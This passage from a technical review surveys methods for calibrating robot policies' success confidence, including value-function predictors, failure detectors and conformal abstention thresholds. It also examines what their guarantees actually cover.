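Here c_d is the probability of the chosen bin in component d. Zollo and Zemel proposed this because components can be miscalibrated in different directions. For example, the gripper opens or closes in nearly every demonstration, while a large wrist rotation may be rare.

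Unlike a single curve, separate curves for each component can change how episodes rank. Suppose episode A has confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 on two components, and episode B has 0.6 and 0.7. A has the higher average, at 0.70 against 0.65. Suppose also that confidence in the first component did not predict past outcomes, so its curve is flat at 0.80, while the second component's curve has α = 5 and β = −2. The corrected averages are 0.71 for A and 0.81 for B, so B ranks higher after correction.

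The improvement still depends on at least one component whose probability varies with success. There are also 14 parameters to fit instead of two. In Zollo and Zemel's tests, each fit used 100 episodes, or 20% of a suite.

### Why the best predictor is a value function

A more ambitious approach is to train a second model to predict success from everything that has happened so far in the episode. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues judge such a model f by a sequential Brier score, which is the ordinary Brier score calculated at each time t:

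BS(f, t) = E[(f(hₜ) − Y)²]

Here hₜ is the history of the episode up to time t, and Y is 1 if the episode eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. To find the best prediction, take one particular history and let p be the probability of success from there. The expected squared error of a prediction f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on f, so the error is smallest when f = p. If the chance of success is 0.7, predicting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.21, while predicting 0.9 gives 0.25.

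The ideal success confidence is a special case of the value function in reinforcement learning. A policy's value function is the total future reward expected from its current situation if it keeps acting as it does now. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode and nothing otherwise. If it succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, which is also the ideal success confidence. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove a more general version for rewards that arrive throughout an episode, in which the predictor adds the rewards already earned to those still expected.

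The practical benefit is that methods for learning value functions can now be used to calibrate robots. The obvious way to train a predictor is to label every step of an episode with its final outcome. This is noisy, because an episode that goes perfectly until the robot drops the cup at the last moment counts as a failure from the first step. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead use temporal-difference learning, in which each estimate learns from the one that follows it:

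1. The computer picks a recorded episode with T steps and outcome y.
2. The network f estimates the chance of success at every step.
3. At each step except the last, the target is the estimate for the next step, made by an older, frozen copy of the network.
4. At the last step, the target is y.
5. The computer adjusts the network to reduce the squared differences between estimates and targets, and occasionally updates the frozen copy.

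The loss for one episode, with f⁻ as the frozen copy, is

G = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ⁻¹ (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

For example, suppose the robot holds a bottle above a rack in 100 recorded episodes and succeeds in 80 of them. In two of the 100, the arm reached this position by an unusual route, and both failed. A predictor trained on final outcomes would estimate a 0% success rate for the unusual route. Temporal-difference learning would estimate about 80%, because the route led to a position from which the robot usually succeeds. The higher estimate is more sensible because two failures are weak evidence against the route. The higher estimate would be wrong, however, if the unusual route left the bottle in a looser grip and the network's input did not show this.

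### How much action probabilities can reveal

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied this method to the sequence of token probabilities a policy produces during an episode. They trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on some tasks and tested it on others. The table shows AUROC on the test tasks, averaged over 21 ways of dividing the tasks.

| Policy and robot | Best untrained score | Probabilities, trained on final outcomes | Probabilities, temporal-difference | Best detector using hidden states |
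|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO long tasks | 0.56 | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.70 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO long tasks | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO long tasks | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| OpenVLA, physical WidowX arm | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, physical Franka arm | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that action probabilities are uninformative. On the LIBERO tasks, the score for OpenVLA's probabilities rose from near chance to 0.727, slightly higher than that of the best detector with access to the network's internal state. The probabilities already contained information about success, but averaging them or taking the least certain one did not extract it.

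Most of OpenVLA's improvement on LIBERO came from having outcome labels, since ordinary training on final outcomes did almost as well as temporal-difference learning. Temporal-difference learning helped more for UniVLA and on the WidowX arm. But it lowered AUROC from 0.69 to 0.65 when the same recurrent network used OpenVLA's hidden states on LIBERO.

The Franka result seriously limits the claim. An AUROC of 0.57 is of little use for gating, and even with hidden states the best result was 0.68. The difference between simulation and reality does not fully explain this, because the WidowX arm is also a physical robot. One possible reason is that the Franka data are balanced within each task, so a detector cannot score better by recognising which tasks are hard, as it might on LIBERO. The 13 Franka tasks are also varied, from closing a door to unfolding a cloth.

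Calibration improved along with ranking. On the held-out LIBERO tasks, the temporal-difference predictor had a Brier score of 0.197 for OpenVLA, compared with about 0.25 for a constant forecast. On the Franka arm, its score was 0.228, a much smaller improvement over the 0.25 that a constant forecast of one half would get.

The trained predictor can also help the robot choose between actions. In another experiment, OpenVLA sampled ten candidate actions at each step, a simulator computed what the robot would see after each one, and the predictor picked the most promising. The success rate on three held-out tasks was 55%, compared with 50% with a predictor trained on final outcomes. Both did better than the unmodified policy. To use this method, a physical robot would need a model that predicts the results of its actions.

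### Detectors that use hidden states

Hidden states, the numbers that a network computes before it produces token probabilities, may retain information that those probabilities lose. Flow-matching policies have hidden states too.

*SAFE* trains a failure detector on the hidden states of a policy's final layer. In its plots of these states for π0-FAST on LIBERO, failed episodes from different tasks moved into the same region, which the paper calls a "failure zone". In one episode, the states stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot. A detector that recognises such a region might work on tasks for which it has no examples of failure.

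The detector is a network with one or two layers, trained on successful and failed episodes. Each episode has a single label, so nobody has to mark the moment at which it went wrong. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here eₜ is the hidden state at step t, g is the small network, and σ is the S-shaped function used in Platt scaling. The total can rise to t, so it can rank episodes but is not a probability. The other version uses a recurrent network and gives a value between 0 and 1.

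Across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, the additive version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best method based on distances between hidden states. For OpenVLA on the long LIBERO tasks, the additive version reached 0.73, while four untrained token scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.54. The detector added less than a millisecond to each prediction.

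Results on the physical Franka arm were weaker here too, and no method scored above 0.64 on held-out tasks. A plot of the hidden states showed no clear failure zone. The researchers suggest that the physical tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common. In simulation, π0-FAST's failures often looked alike, with the arm moving erratically into odd positions. Such a detector may therefore generalise better when a policy's failures are similar across tasks.

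### Learning from successful episodes

Collecting failures on a physical robot can be expensive or dangerous, and no collection will include every way a robot can fail. Some methods therefore learn only from examples of success.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* introduced a method called FIPER, which combines the action entropy score described earlier with a test for unfamiliar observations. The test uses two small networks that take the policy's encoding of the camera image as input. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on successful episodes. Their outputs are similar on familiar images and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, so the size of the difference measures novelty.

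FIPER raises an alarm only when both novelty and action entropy have been high over a short period. It requires both because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and a familiar scene may offer several good actions. In tests on five tasks, with 10 or 50 successful episodes for calibration, balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for novelty alone and 0.74 for entropy alone. With the same type of threshold, an alarm triggered by either score would have interrupted about 95% of successful episodes.

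At the researchers' preferred setting, FIPER detected 91% of failures but also raised false alarms in 35% of successes. A more cautious threshold detected 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successes, with the same balanced accuracy. The method needs no failures for training, but the researchers chose its window length and threshold type by comparing results on the test tasks, which included failures. They tested only single-task policies, so the results may not apply to large VLAs.

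Novelty and entropy may not reveal that a robot is steadily pursuing the wrong object. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of failure by measuring which parts of the image influence the policy's next action. At each prediction, its monitor takes the network's attention, which is the weight it places on each patch of the image, and adjusts it for that patch's effect on the predicted action. The monitor then adds up the adjusted weights for four groups: the objects named in the instruction, the other object with the most attention, all remaining objects, and the gripper. For "put the bowl on the plate", attention on a stove would count towards a competing object.

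The monitor compares the changes in these four values over time with those in a successful episode. Robots work at different speeds, so it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of a sequence to find the best match without changing their order. One measure rises when attention departs from the successful pattern. Another stays high if the pattern never reaches its end, which can detect a robot that is stuck. The monitor stops the robot if either measure stays too high for three seconds.

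Darwish and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Goal with 130 rephrased instructions per policy. The last two columns of the table show the share of failures the same rule stopped when it used other signals.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median time of stop | Policy uncertainty | Detector trained on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s | 15% | 73% |
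| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s | not available | 100% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s | 60% | 80% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s | 91% | 82% |

The monitor was the only signal in the comparison that stopped at least 87% of failures for every policy, although some others did better on individual policies. But the test suited the monitor, because new wordings are likely to cause the kind of confusion between objects that it measures, and the objects always started in the same places. Failed episodes also ran for the full 20 seconds while successful ones ended early, which gave the monitor more time to stop the failures. Darwish and colleagues did not compare the monitor with a simple timer.

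Some of the benefit also comes from having a successful episode to compare with. When the researchers applied the same time warping to the robot's actions instead of its attention, they stopped 72% of OpenVLA's failures, 80% of OpenVLA-OFT's, and all of the other two policies' failures. Using attention still gave some further benefit for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. In most of the failures that the attention method didn't catch, the policy attended to the correct object but the gripper missed it.

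The same study shows why a check on the named object may be needed. The researchers generated 87 new instructions by combining familiar verbs and objects, and judged 24 feasible. None of the four policies completed any of the 24. In 43 of the 87 episodes, OpenVLA carried out or attempted a task from its training instead of the one in the instruction. Since OpenVLA had been trained on these movements, its action probabilities could well have been high while it did the wrong task.

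### Familiarity combined with calibration

*VLAConf* learns mostly from successful demonstrations but uses a few labelled episodes to turn its score into a probability. It first estimates how often the policy was in a similar situation during successful demonstrations.

To do this, the computer assigns 64 random values, each +1 or −1, to every step of every demonstration. A small network learns to predict these values from the policy's hidden state, the robot's joint and gripper readings, and the step number. If a situation occurs only once, the network can memorise its values, and the average square of its predictions is 1. If a situation occurs n times, each time with new random values, the best prediction is their average. Positive and negative values then partly cancel, and the expected square is

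E[(average of n random signs)²] = 1/n

A situation that occurred 100 times would score 0.01, so a high score indicates an unfamiliar situation. Real situations never repeat exactly, but the network gives similar predictions for similar hidden states, so the score acts as an approximate count. The step number matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after one.

Platt scaling then converts the average or highest score so far into a probability of success. This is more useful than scaling raw confidence because the score already contains information about which episodes will fail. The table shows results for π0.5 halfway through an episode, averaged over three LIBERO suites.

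| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD, another measure of familiarity | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant forecast has by far the best ECE but cannot identify any failures. VLAConf has by far the best AUROC, despite having the worst ECE. Logistic regression, a simple linear model trained directly on outcomes, nearly matched VLAConf's Brier score, although calibration used only 50 episodes per suite. With success rates of about 91%, those 50 would have included only four or five failures.

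Part of VLAConf's high AUROC may come from elapsed time. The halfway point again depends on the episode's length, so it usually comes later in failed episodes, which gives the score more steps to reach a high value. The network also receives the step number directly. Without it, the average Brier score for π0.5 rose from 0.067 to 0.088, about the same as a constant forecast. The researchers conclude that familiarity has to be judged relative to the stage of the task. That is plausible, but the network may also have learned that late steps are rare in successful demonstrations.

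Before the robot moves, elapsed time cannot improve the prediction, and VLAConf's advantage disappears. Its average Brier score for π0.5 at that point was 0.082, slightly worse than the 0.079 that forecasting each suite's actual success rate would have given.

The study also tested two altered versions of LIBERO, with changes to features such as lighting, camera position and object layout. ECE for π0.5 remained low, at 0.020 and 0.043, but the researchers had fitted a new Platt curve to labelled episodes from each altered suite before testing on the rest. The familiarity score can therefore still be useful after a change if someone first collects outcomes under the new conditions. The results do not show that a robot would remain calibrated when conditions change without warning, which is when a gate is most needed.

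On a physical Franka arm, the Brier score was no better than a constant forecast on any of three tasks.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant forecast has the advantage of being given each task's success rate in advance. VLAConf may also have ranked the episodes better than these scores suggest, but the study does not report AUROC for the physical robot.

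### Retraining the policy itself

The methods so far leave the policy unchanged. Godwin instead retrains OpenVLA so that its own token probabilities are higher in successful episodes than in failed ones. The method, CalVLA, pairs a moment from a successful episode with a moment from a failed episode of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through. The loss for a pair is

L = [max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]²

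Here c⁺ and c⁻ are the policy's average top-token probabilities in the successful episode and the failed one. If they are 0.85 and 0.80, the loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. The loss reaches zero once confidence is at least 0.2 higher in the successful episode than in the failed one. Godwin trained a small set of added weights on 11,378 such episode pairs.

On 100 test episodes from the long LIBERO tasks, AUROC rose from 0.4485, using the least certain component, to an average of 0.739 over three training runs, using the average over components. Using the least certain component for both gave nearly the same result, 0.733. A policy's own probabilities can therefore become a useful warning signal without a separate detector.

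The retrained policy may also perform slightly worse. The original succeeded in 58 of the 100 test episodes, and the three retrained versions in 58, 54 and 53, an average of 55. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but retraining could plausibly do harm. A failed episode often begins with correct actions, and the loss lowers the policy's confidence in those too. Changing the probabilities can also change which bin is the most probable, and therefore what the robot does.

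A linear probe is much simpler than CalVLA and may work just as well. Godwin trained one, a weighted sum of the unchanged policy's hidden states, on the same kind of outcomes, and it had an AUROC of 0.644. CalVLA's AUROC was 0.096 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.202, so it is unclear from this test which is better. On a separate set of 50 validation episodes, the probe scored higher, with 0.70 against 0.63 for CalVLA. Because the probe cannot affect the robot's success rate, it is the safer choice unless further tests show a clear benefit from retraining.

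### What a correction requires

The methods differ in what a developer must have before using them.

| Method | Recorded episodes | Access to the policy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Successes and failures | Any confidence score | Probability |
| Prompt ensemble | None | Any confidence score | Confidence score |
| Temporal-difference learning on action probabilities | Successes and failures | Token probabilities | Probability |
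| Detector on hidden states | Successes and failures | Hidden states | Risk score |
| Novelty and action entropy | Successes | Image encodings and repeated samples | Alarm |
| Attention monitor | Successes | Attention and gradients | Alarm |
| Familiarity score with Platt scaling | Demonstrations, plus some successes and failures | Hidden states | Probability |
| Retraining | Successes and failures | Weights | Confidence score |

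Labelled failures become harder to obtain as policies improve. A policy that succeeds 97% of the time would need about 1,700 episodes to produce 50 failures. *SAFE* collected 780 episodes on a physical Franka robot, half of them failures. Godwin suggests using past attempts that a person supervised, or simulated failures checked against real observations, but tested neither.

Access can be just as restrictive. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues emphasise that their method can work with action probabilities alone, which matters because companies that offer models over the internet often withhold hidden states. This helps only if the model has action probabilities. A developer who rents a flow-matching policy and receives only movements can compare repeated samples or train a detector on images from the robot's own cameras, but cannot use most of the methods in the table.

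Even a good estimator may not work outside the setting it was trained in. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues took the predictor they had trained on OpenVLA's LIBERO episodes and applied it to OpenVLA on the WidowX arm. AUROC fell to 0.54, and the Brier score was 0.413, much worse than always predicting one half. A predictor trained on WidowX episodes had reached an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out tasks with the same arm.

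The value function is also specific to one policy. If a developer fine-tunes the policy or gives the robot a new gripper, the chance of success from the same situation can change. The recorded outcomes then describe the old system, so the developer needs new ones to check whether the estimator is still right.

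## Choosing when to abstain, and what a guarantee covers

Once a robot can estimate its chance of success, its operator must decide how high the estimate has to be before the robot acts. Researchers have studied this choice for classifiers since the 1950s. They call it classification with a reject option, or selective classification, because the system answers some cases and abstains on the rest.

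In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, so the model cannot tell which answer is right, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. They point out that a model trained only to predict outputs from inputs can flag ambiguous cases but not unfamiliar ones. A policy's action probabilities have the same limitation.

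### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the standard definitions. Let g(x) be 1 if the system acts on case x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ(x) be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Each threshold gives one pair of risk and coverage values, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a robot attempts ten episodes. In order from highest to lowest confidence, the outcomes are three successes, a failure, three successes, two failures and a success.

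| Episodes accepted | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 40% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Failures accepted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 25% | 14% | 25% | 30% |

A perfect ranking would place all seven successes ahead of the first failure, while a random ranking would have an average selective risk of 30% at every coverage. This score's ranking falls between the two, and its selective risk does not always fall as the threshold tightens. Accepting four episodes instead of seven raises the risk from 14% to 25%, because the gate rejects three more successes and still accepts the failure. Such increases are a problem for some of the guarantees discussed below.

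A gate that must never allow a failure, which means a selective risk of zero, may never let the robot move. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied when zero risk is possible, under the generous assumption that one of the candidate rules is perfect and the data contain no noise. Like the ensemble scores for robots, their strategy uses disagreement, abstaining whenever the rules that fit the training data give different answers. With a finite number of candidate rules, coverage approaches 100% as the data grow. With infinitely many, even for rules as simple as a straight boundary between two classes, some data distributions force a zero-risk system to abstain on everything. Zero risk is harder still for a robot, because two attempts from the same starting arrangement can end differently.

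### The threshold that follows from the costs

The alternative is to accept some risk and ask how much is worth taking. Suppose that a failed episode costs L, withholding the action costs h, and a success costs nothing. If the robot succeeds with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Acting is cheaper than abstaining when (1 − p)L < h, which means

p > 1 − h/L

If a failure is twice as bad as a stop, the robot should act whenever its chance of success is above 0.5. If a failure is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9, and if it is 100 times as bad, to 0.99. If a stop is worse than a failure, the robot should always act.

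This is a version of the rule in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule that Wang and colleagues applied to language models is another version, in which the penalty for abstaining is losing the point that a correct answer would have earned. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a penalty that can vary from case to case, which suits robots. Stopping does little harm while the gripper is empty and more while it holds a full glass at an angle, so the confidence threshold for continuing should be lower when it holds the glass.

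The p in the formula is the true probability of success. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, for vision-language models, the largest class probability is the best score for abstaining if it is calibrated, but that calibrated probabilities are often impossible to obtain when a model can produce any sentence. Policies that generate continuous movements have much the same problem.

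The gate does not need an accurate probability everywhere, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, the robot should abstain whether its chance of success is 0.60 or 0.90, but the estimate must be accurate enough to distinguish 0.985 from 0.995.

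Costs can also be hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of choosing a cost for disengaging a car's autopilot. They instead let the user choose a maximum selective risk, and look for the threshold with the highest coverage that meets it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best strategy for this problem is the same kind of rule as Chow's, which accepts the cases with the lowest probability of failure, up to some cutoff.

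The cutoffs can still differ. Suppose that half of a robot's tasks fail 1% of the time and the other half fail 9% of the time. If a failure is 20 times as bad as a stop, Chow's rule allows a failure probability of up to 5%, so the robot attempts only the easier half. An operator who instead asks for a selective risk of at most 5% will let it attempt everything, because the average failure rate is exactly 5%. The robot then attempts the hard tasks even though, by the operator's own weighting of failures and stops, it would do better to stop on each of them.

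### How many episodes a 99% threshold needs

A threshold of 0.99 is easy to write down and hard to check. Zollo and Zemel sorted 500 episodes into 12 groups, or about 42 per group. Suppose that the robot succeeds in all 42 episodes of its most confident group. If the true failure rate in that group is b, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

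b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 42, the bound is about 7%, so 42 episodes without a failure are compatible with a success rate as low as 93%. Supporting a rate of 99% takes about 300 episodes with no failures, or about 470 with one.

A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99% barely meets the standard, and it has only about a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 300 episodes without a failure. To have an even chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 430 episodes. The 300 episodes must also be ones that the gate accepted, so with 60% coverage the test requires about 500 attempts.

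Trying several thresholds on the same episodes adds to the requirement, because one of them may look safe by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, allows for this. It sorts m labelled cases by confidence and searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about log₂ m tries. At each try it calculates an exact upper bound on the failure rate among the accepted cases, and it divides the permitted chance of error equally among the tries. The bound then holds, within that permitted chance of error, for whichever threshold the search selects.

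With 500 episodes, the search takes nine tries, so each must meet a standard of 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, instead of 0.05. Even if the robot succeeded in all 500 episodes and the gate accepted every one, the bound on its failure rate would be 1.03%. The usual 500 LIBERO episodes per suite are therefore slightly too few for this method to certify a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence.

Labelled images are much easier to collect than robot episodes, and the method worked well on them. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to set the threshold for a classifier with an error rate of roughly 6.5%. They could guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, an error rate below 1% on the cases the classifier answered, which were 78% of the total. On separate test images, the error rate for answered cases was 0.92%.

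The bound still holds when the confidence score is poor, but the target may be unattainable. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the top softmax probability gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage. A score based on randomly switching off parts of the network gave more than 20% at the same coverage. The choice of score mattered more here than in the activity-recognition tests of Gaus and colleagues, where seven scores led to nearly the same decisions.

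### A check at every step

A classifier decides once per image, but a robot's gate may check its score hundreds of times in an episode. Each check is another chance to stop a robot that would have succeeded. If each one has a 1% chance of causing a false stop, and the checks are independent, the probability that a sound episode of 220 steps reaches its end is

0.99²²⁰ ≈ 0.11

The gate would therefore halt 89% of the episodes that would have succeeded. To halt only 10% of them, it would need a false-stop rate of about one in 2,100 checks. A policy that executes ten movements before predicting again is checked only 22 times in the same episode, so a false-stop rate of 1% per check would halt 20% of its successful episodes.

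Real checks are not independent, because consecutive camera images are similar and get similar scores. If the same 1% of episodes produced all the false alarms, the gate would halt only 1% of successful episodes. An engineer cannot calculate the share of successful episodes halted from the rate per step, and has to measure it on complete episodes.

The same arithmetic applies to harm. If every permitted action has an independent 1% chance of damaging something, an episode with 22 such actions has a 20% chance of damage. So a safety figure for one action can look much better than the figure for a whole task.

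### A limit on false stops

Conformal methods can solve the problem of repeated checks by treating a whole episode as one case. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The engineer records M successful episodes with the gate switched off.
2. For each episode, the computer keeps only the highest risk score that it reached.
3. The computer sorts these M values and uses the one in position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold. Here δ is the permitted share of false stops.

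With M = 50 and δ = 0.10, the threshold is the 46th value. If a new successful episode comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 positions among the old ones. Five of those positions lie above the 46th value, so the chance of a false stop at any time in the episode is 5/51, or 9.8%. This holds whatever the shape of the scores' distribution or the quality of the policy.

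The number of episodes limits how small δ can be. With ten episodes, the highest possible threshold is the largest recorded value, and a new successful episode exceeds it with probability 1/11 (9.1%). Guaranteeing a lower rate requires more episodes or further assumptions, unless the robot is never stopped.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses this approach for FIPER, the monitor that combines novelty with action entropy. One version has a constant threshold like the one above, and another has a band that varies during the episode. The paper proves that either version limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole successful episode. The same limit applies to FIPER's combined alarm, which sounds only when both scores are too high and so cannot be more frequent than either score's alarm alone.

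The proof doesn't guarantee that the gate catches any share of failures, as the paper acknowledges. A gate could draw a random number at the start of each episode and stop the robot if the number is in the top 10%. It would meet a 10% limit on false stops exactly but catch only 10% of failures, because the number is unrelated to the robot. A limit on false stops also leaves selective risk almost unconstrained. If a policy fails in 20% of episodes and the gate stops 10% of the successes, selective risk could be anywhere from zero, if the gate catches every failure, to 22%, if it catches none, which is slightly worse than the 20% risk without a gate.

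In FIPER's results, the two thresholds covered by the guarantee detected fewer failures than the paper's preferred threshold, which is not covered. The preferred threshold is set separately for each time step and detected 91% of failures. The band, a more cautious threshold, detected 72%, and the constant threshold detected 59%.

Even the guaranteed versions stopped more successful episodes than their nominal limits allowed. Averaged over limits from 1% to 10%, whose mean is 5.5%, the band stopped 16% of successful episodes and the constant threshold stopped 13%. The proof applies only to successes under familiar conditions, but the tests also included altered objects and positions. The researchers also trained the novelty detector and set the thresholds on the same episodes, although the proof requires separate ones. Each physical task had only ten calibration episodes, too few to guarantee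 any limit below 9.1%. The published results do not show how much each of these problems contributed to the excess.

An engineer who has recorded failures can instead set the threshold from failed episodes. This limits the share of new failures that the gate misses, but it doesn't limit false stops. A 5% limit on missed failures requires at least 19 recorded failures, which are slow to collect from a policy that rarely fails. The limit holds only if new failures resemble the recorded ones.

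### A limit on harmful actions

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal methods so that they can limit the average of a chosen loss. For a gate, the loss can be 1 if the robot acts and causes harm, and 0 if it acts safely or abstains. The method picks the most permissive threshold for which

(harmful executions in the calibration data + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

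Here n is the number of calibration cases and α is the limit. With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, the gate may allow up to four harmful executions in the calibration data. The numerator includes an extra 1 because the method counts the next case as harmful in advance. If the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, the average chance of a harmful execution is at most α.

The proof requires the loss to be monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold never increases it. The loss from harmful executions is monotone because a stricter threshold can only turn actions into abstentions.

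The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that an engineer might have collected. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. This does not violate the guarantee, but an engineer has only one calibration set and cannot tell whether it leads to a risk above the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method gives a stronger guarantee, that no more than a chosen share of calibration sets will lead to a threshold whose risk exceeds the target.

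### BOKBO's abstention rule

Singh and colleagues applied conformal risk control to VLAs that choose among several candidate actions. Such a system executes one of the candidates even if all of them are dangerous. BOKBO adds the option of executing none.

Its score comes from the small network that Singh and colleagues trained to predict violations of a task's force limit. The robot acts if the predicted risk is no higher than a threshold τ. To set τ, the researchers require that

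(1/n) · (calibration decisions with risk ≤ τ that led to a violation) ≤ ε − 1/(n + 1)

Here ε is the target, usually 5%. The paper's formula selects the smallest τ that satisfies this, which would stop the robot from ever acting, so the rule makes sense only with the largest τ. With 375 calibration decisions, the rule allows at most 17 executed violations.

The table shows results for OpenVLA-OFT on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. The third column gives the 5th and 95th percentiles across repeated random splits of the data.

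| Rule | Violations among executed actions | Range across splits | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 8.6% | not reported | 100% |
| Threshold chosen on held-out data | 3.4% | 2.0% to 14.3% | 79% |
| BOKBO | 3.1% | 1.8% to 6.1% | 80% |
| BOKBO, separate threshold for each task | 3.4% | 2.2% to 5.8% | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of violations | 0% | not reported | 91% |

The gate reduced violations by almost two thirds while stopping one action in five. An ordinary threshold chosen on held-out data did almost as well in a typical split, so most of the improvement came from the learned predictor. The conformal rule mainly helped in the worst splits, where the ordinary threshold allowed far more violations.

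The violation rate among executed actions stayed within 5% on 94% of splits in the larger experiment and on 86% in a smaller one with a fifth as many test situations. In the smaller experiment, that share fell to 15% when Singh and colleagues used the policy's own confidence as the score, and to 12% when they used disagreement between the candidates. Both scores mostly reflected the noise that the researchers had added to the actions.

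### What the BOKBO bound covers

Singh and colleagues state a theorem that the violation rate among executed actions is at most ε. Their calibration formula does not support this, because it divides the number of executed violations by the number of all decisions, including those in which the robot abstained. It therefore limits the joint probability that the robot acts and causes a violation. The rate among executed actions is

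P(violation | act) = P(act and violation) / P(act) ≤ ε / coverage

A joint limit of 5% allows a violation rate among executed actions of up to 6.25% at 80% coverage and up to 25% at 20% coverage.

A gate can meet a joint limit even if its score is a random number. Suppose that 8.6% of actions cause violations. The gate can meet a limit of 5% by executing only 58% of the actions, because 0.58 × 0.086 is about 0.05. But 8.6% of the executed actions still cause violations, the same rate as without a gate.

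The theorem places no condition on the quality of the score, so if it were true, it would also hold for policy confidence. The paper's results suggest that it doesn't. When the candidates came from the policy's token probabilities and the gate used policy confidence, the median violation rate among executed actions was 6.7%, above the supposed limit of 5%. The learned predictor stayed within that limit in most splits because it ranked actions well enough, which the theorem does not guarantee.

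The difficulty is general. Selective risk is a ratio, and a stricter threshold can raise it, as in the example with ten episodes. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, handles this by measuring how much the chosen threshold depends on any single calibration case. Suppose the cases are in order of confidence, and removing one of them moves the threshold by at most K places. His analysis then gives

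selective risk ≤ α + 2(1 − α) · E[K] / ((n + 1) · coverage)

for limits α below one half. (His published version omits the division by coverage, but it follows from his definition of the loss.) With 375 cases, a limit of 5% and 80% coverage, an average K of 1 raises the bound to 5.6%, and an average K of 5 raises it to 8.2%. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the score ranks cases well, and suggests estimating it by resampling the calibration data.

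Another repair, from Angelopoulos and colleagues, makes the loss monotone by replacing each case's loss with the worst value it takes at any stricter threshold. This is far too cautious for selective risk. The usual loss assigns a small penalty for abstaining on a success, so every success would carry that penalty at every threshold, and no threshold would pass.

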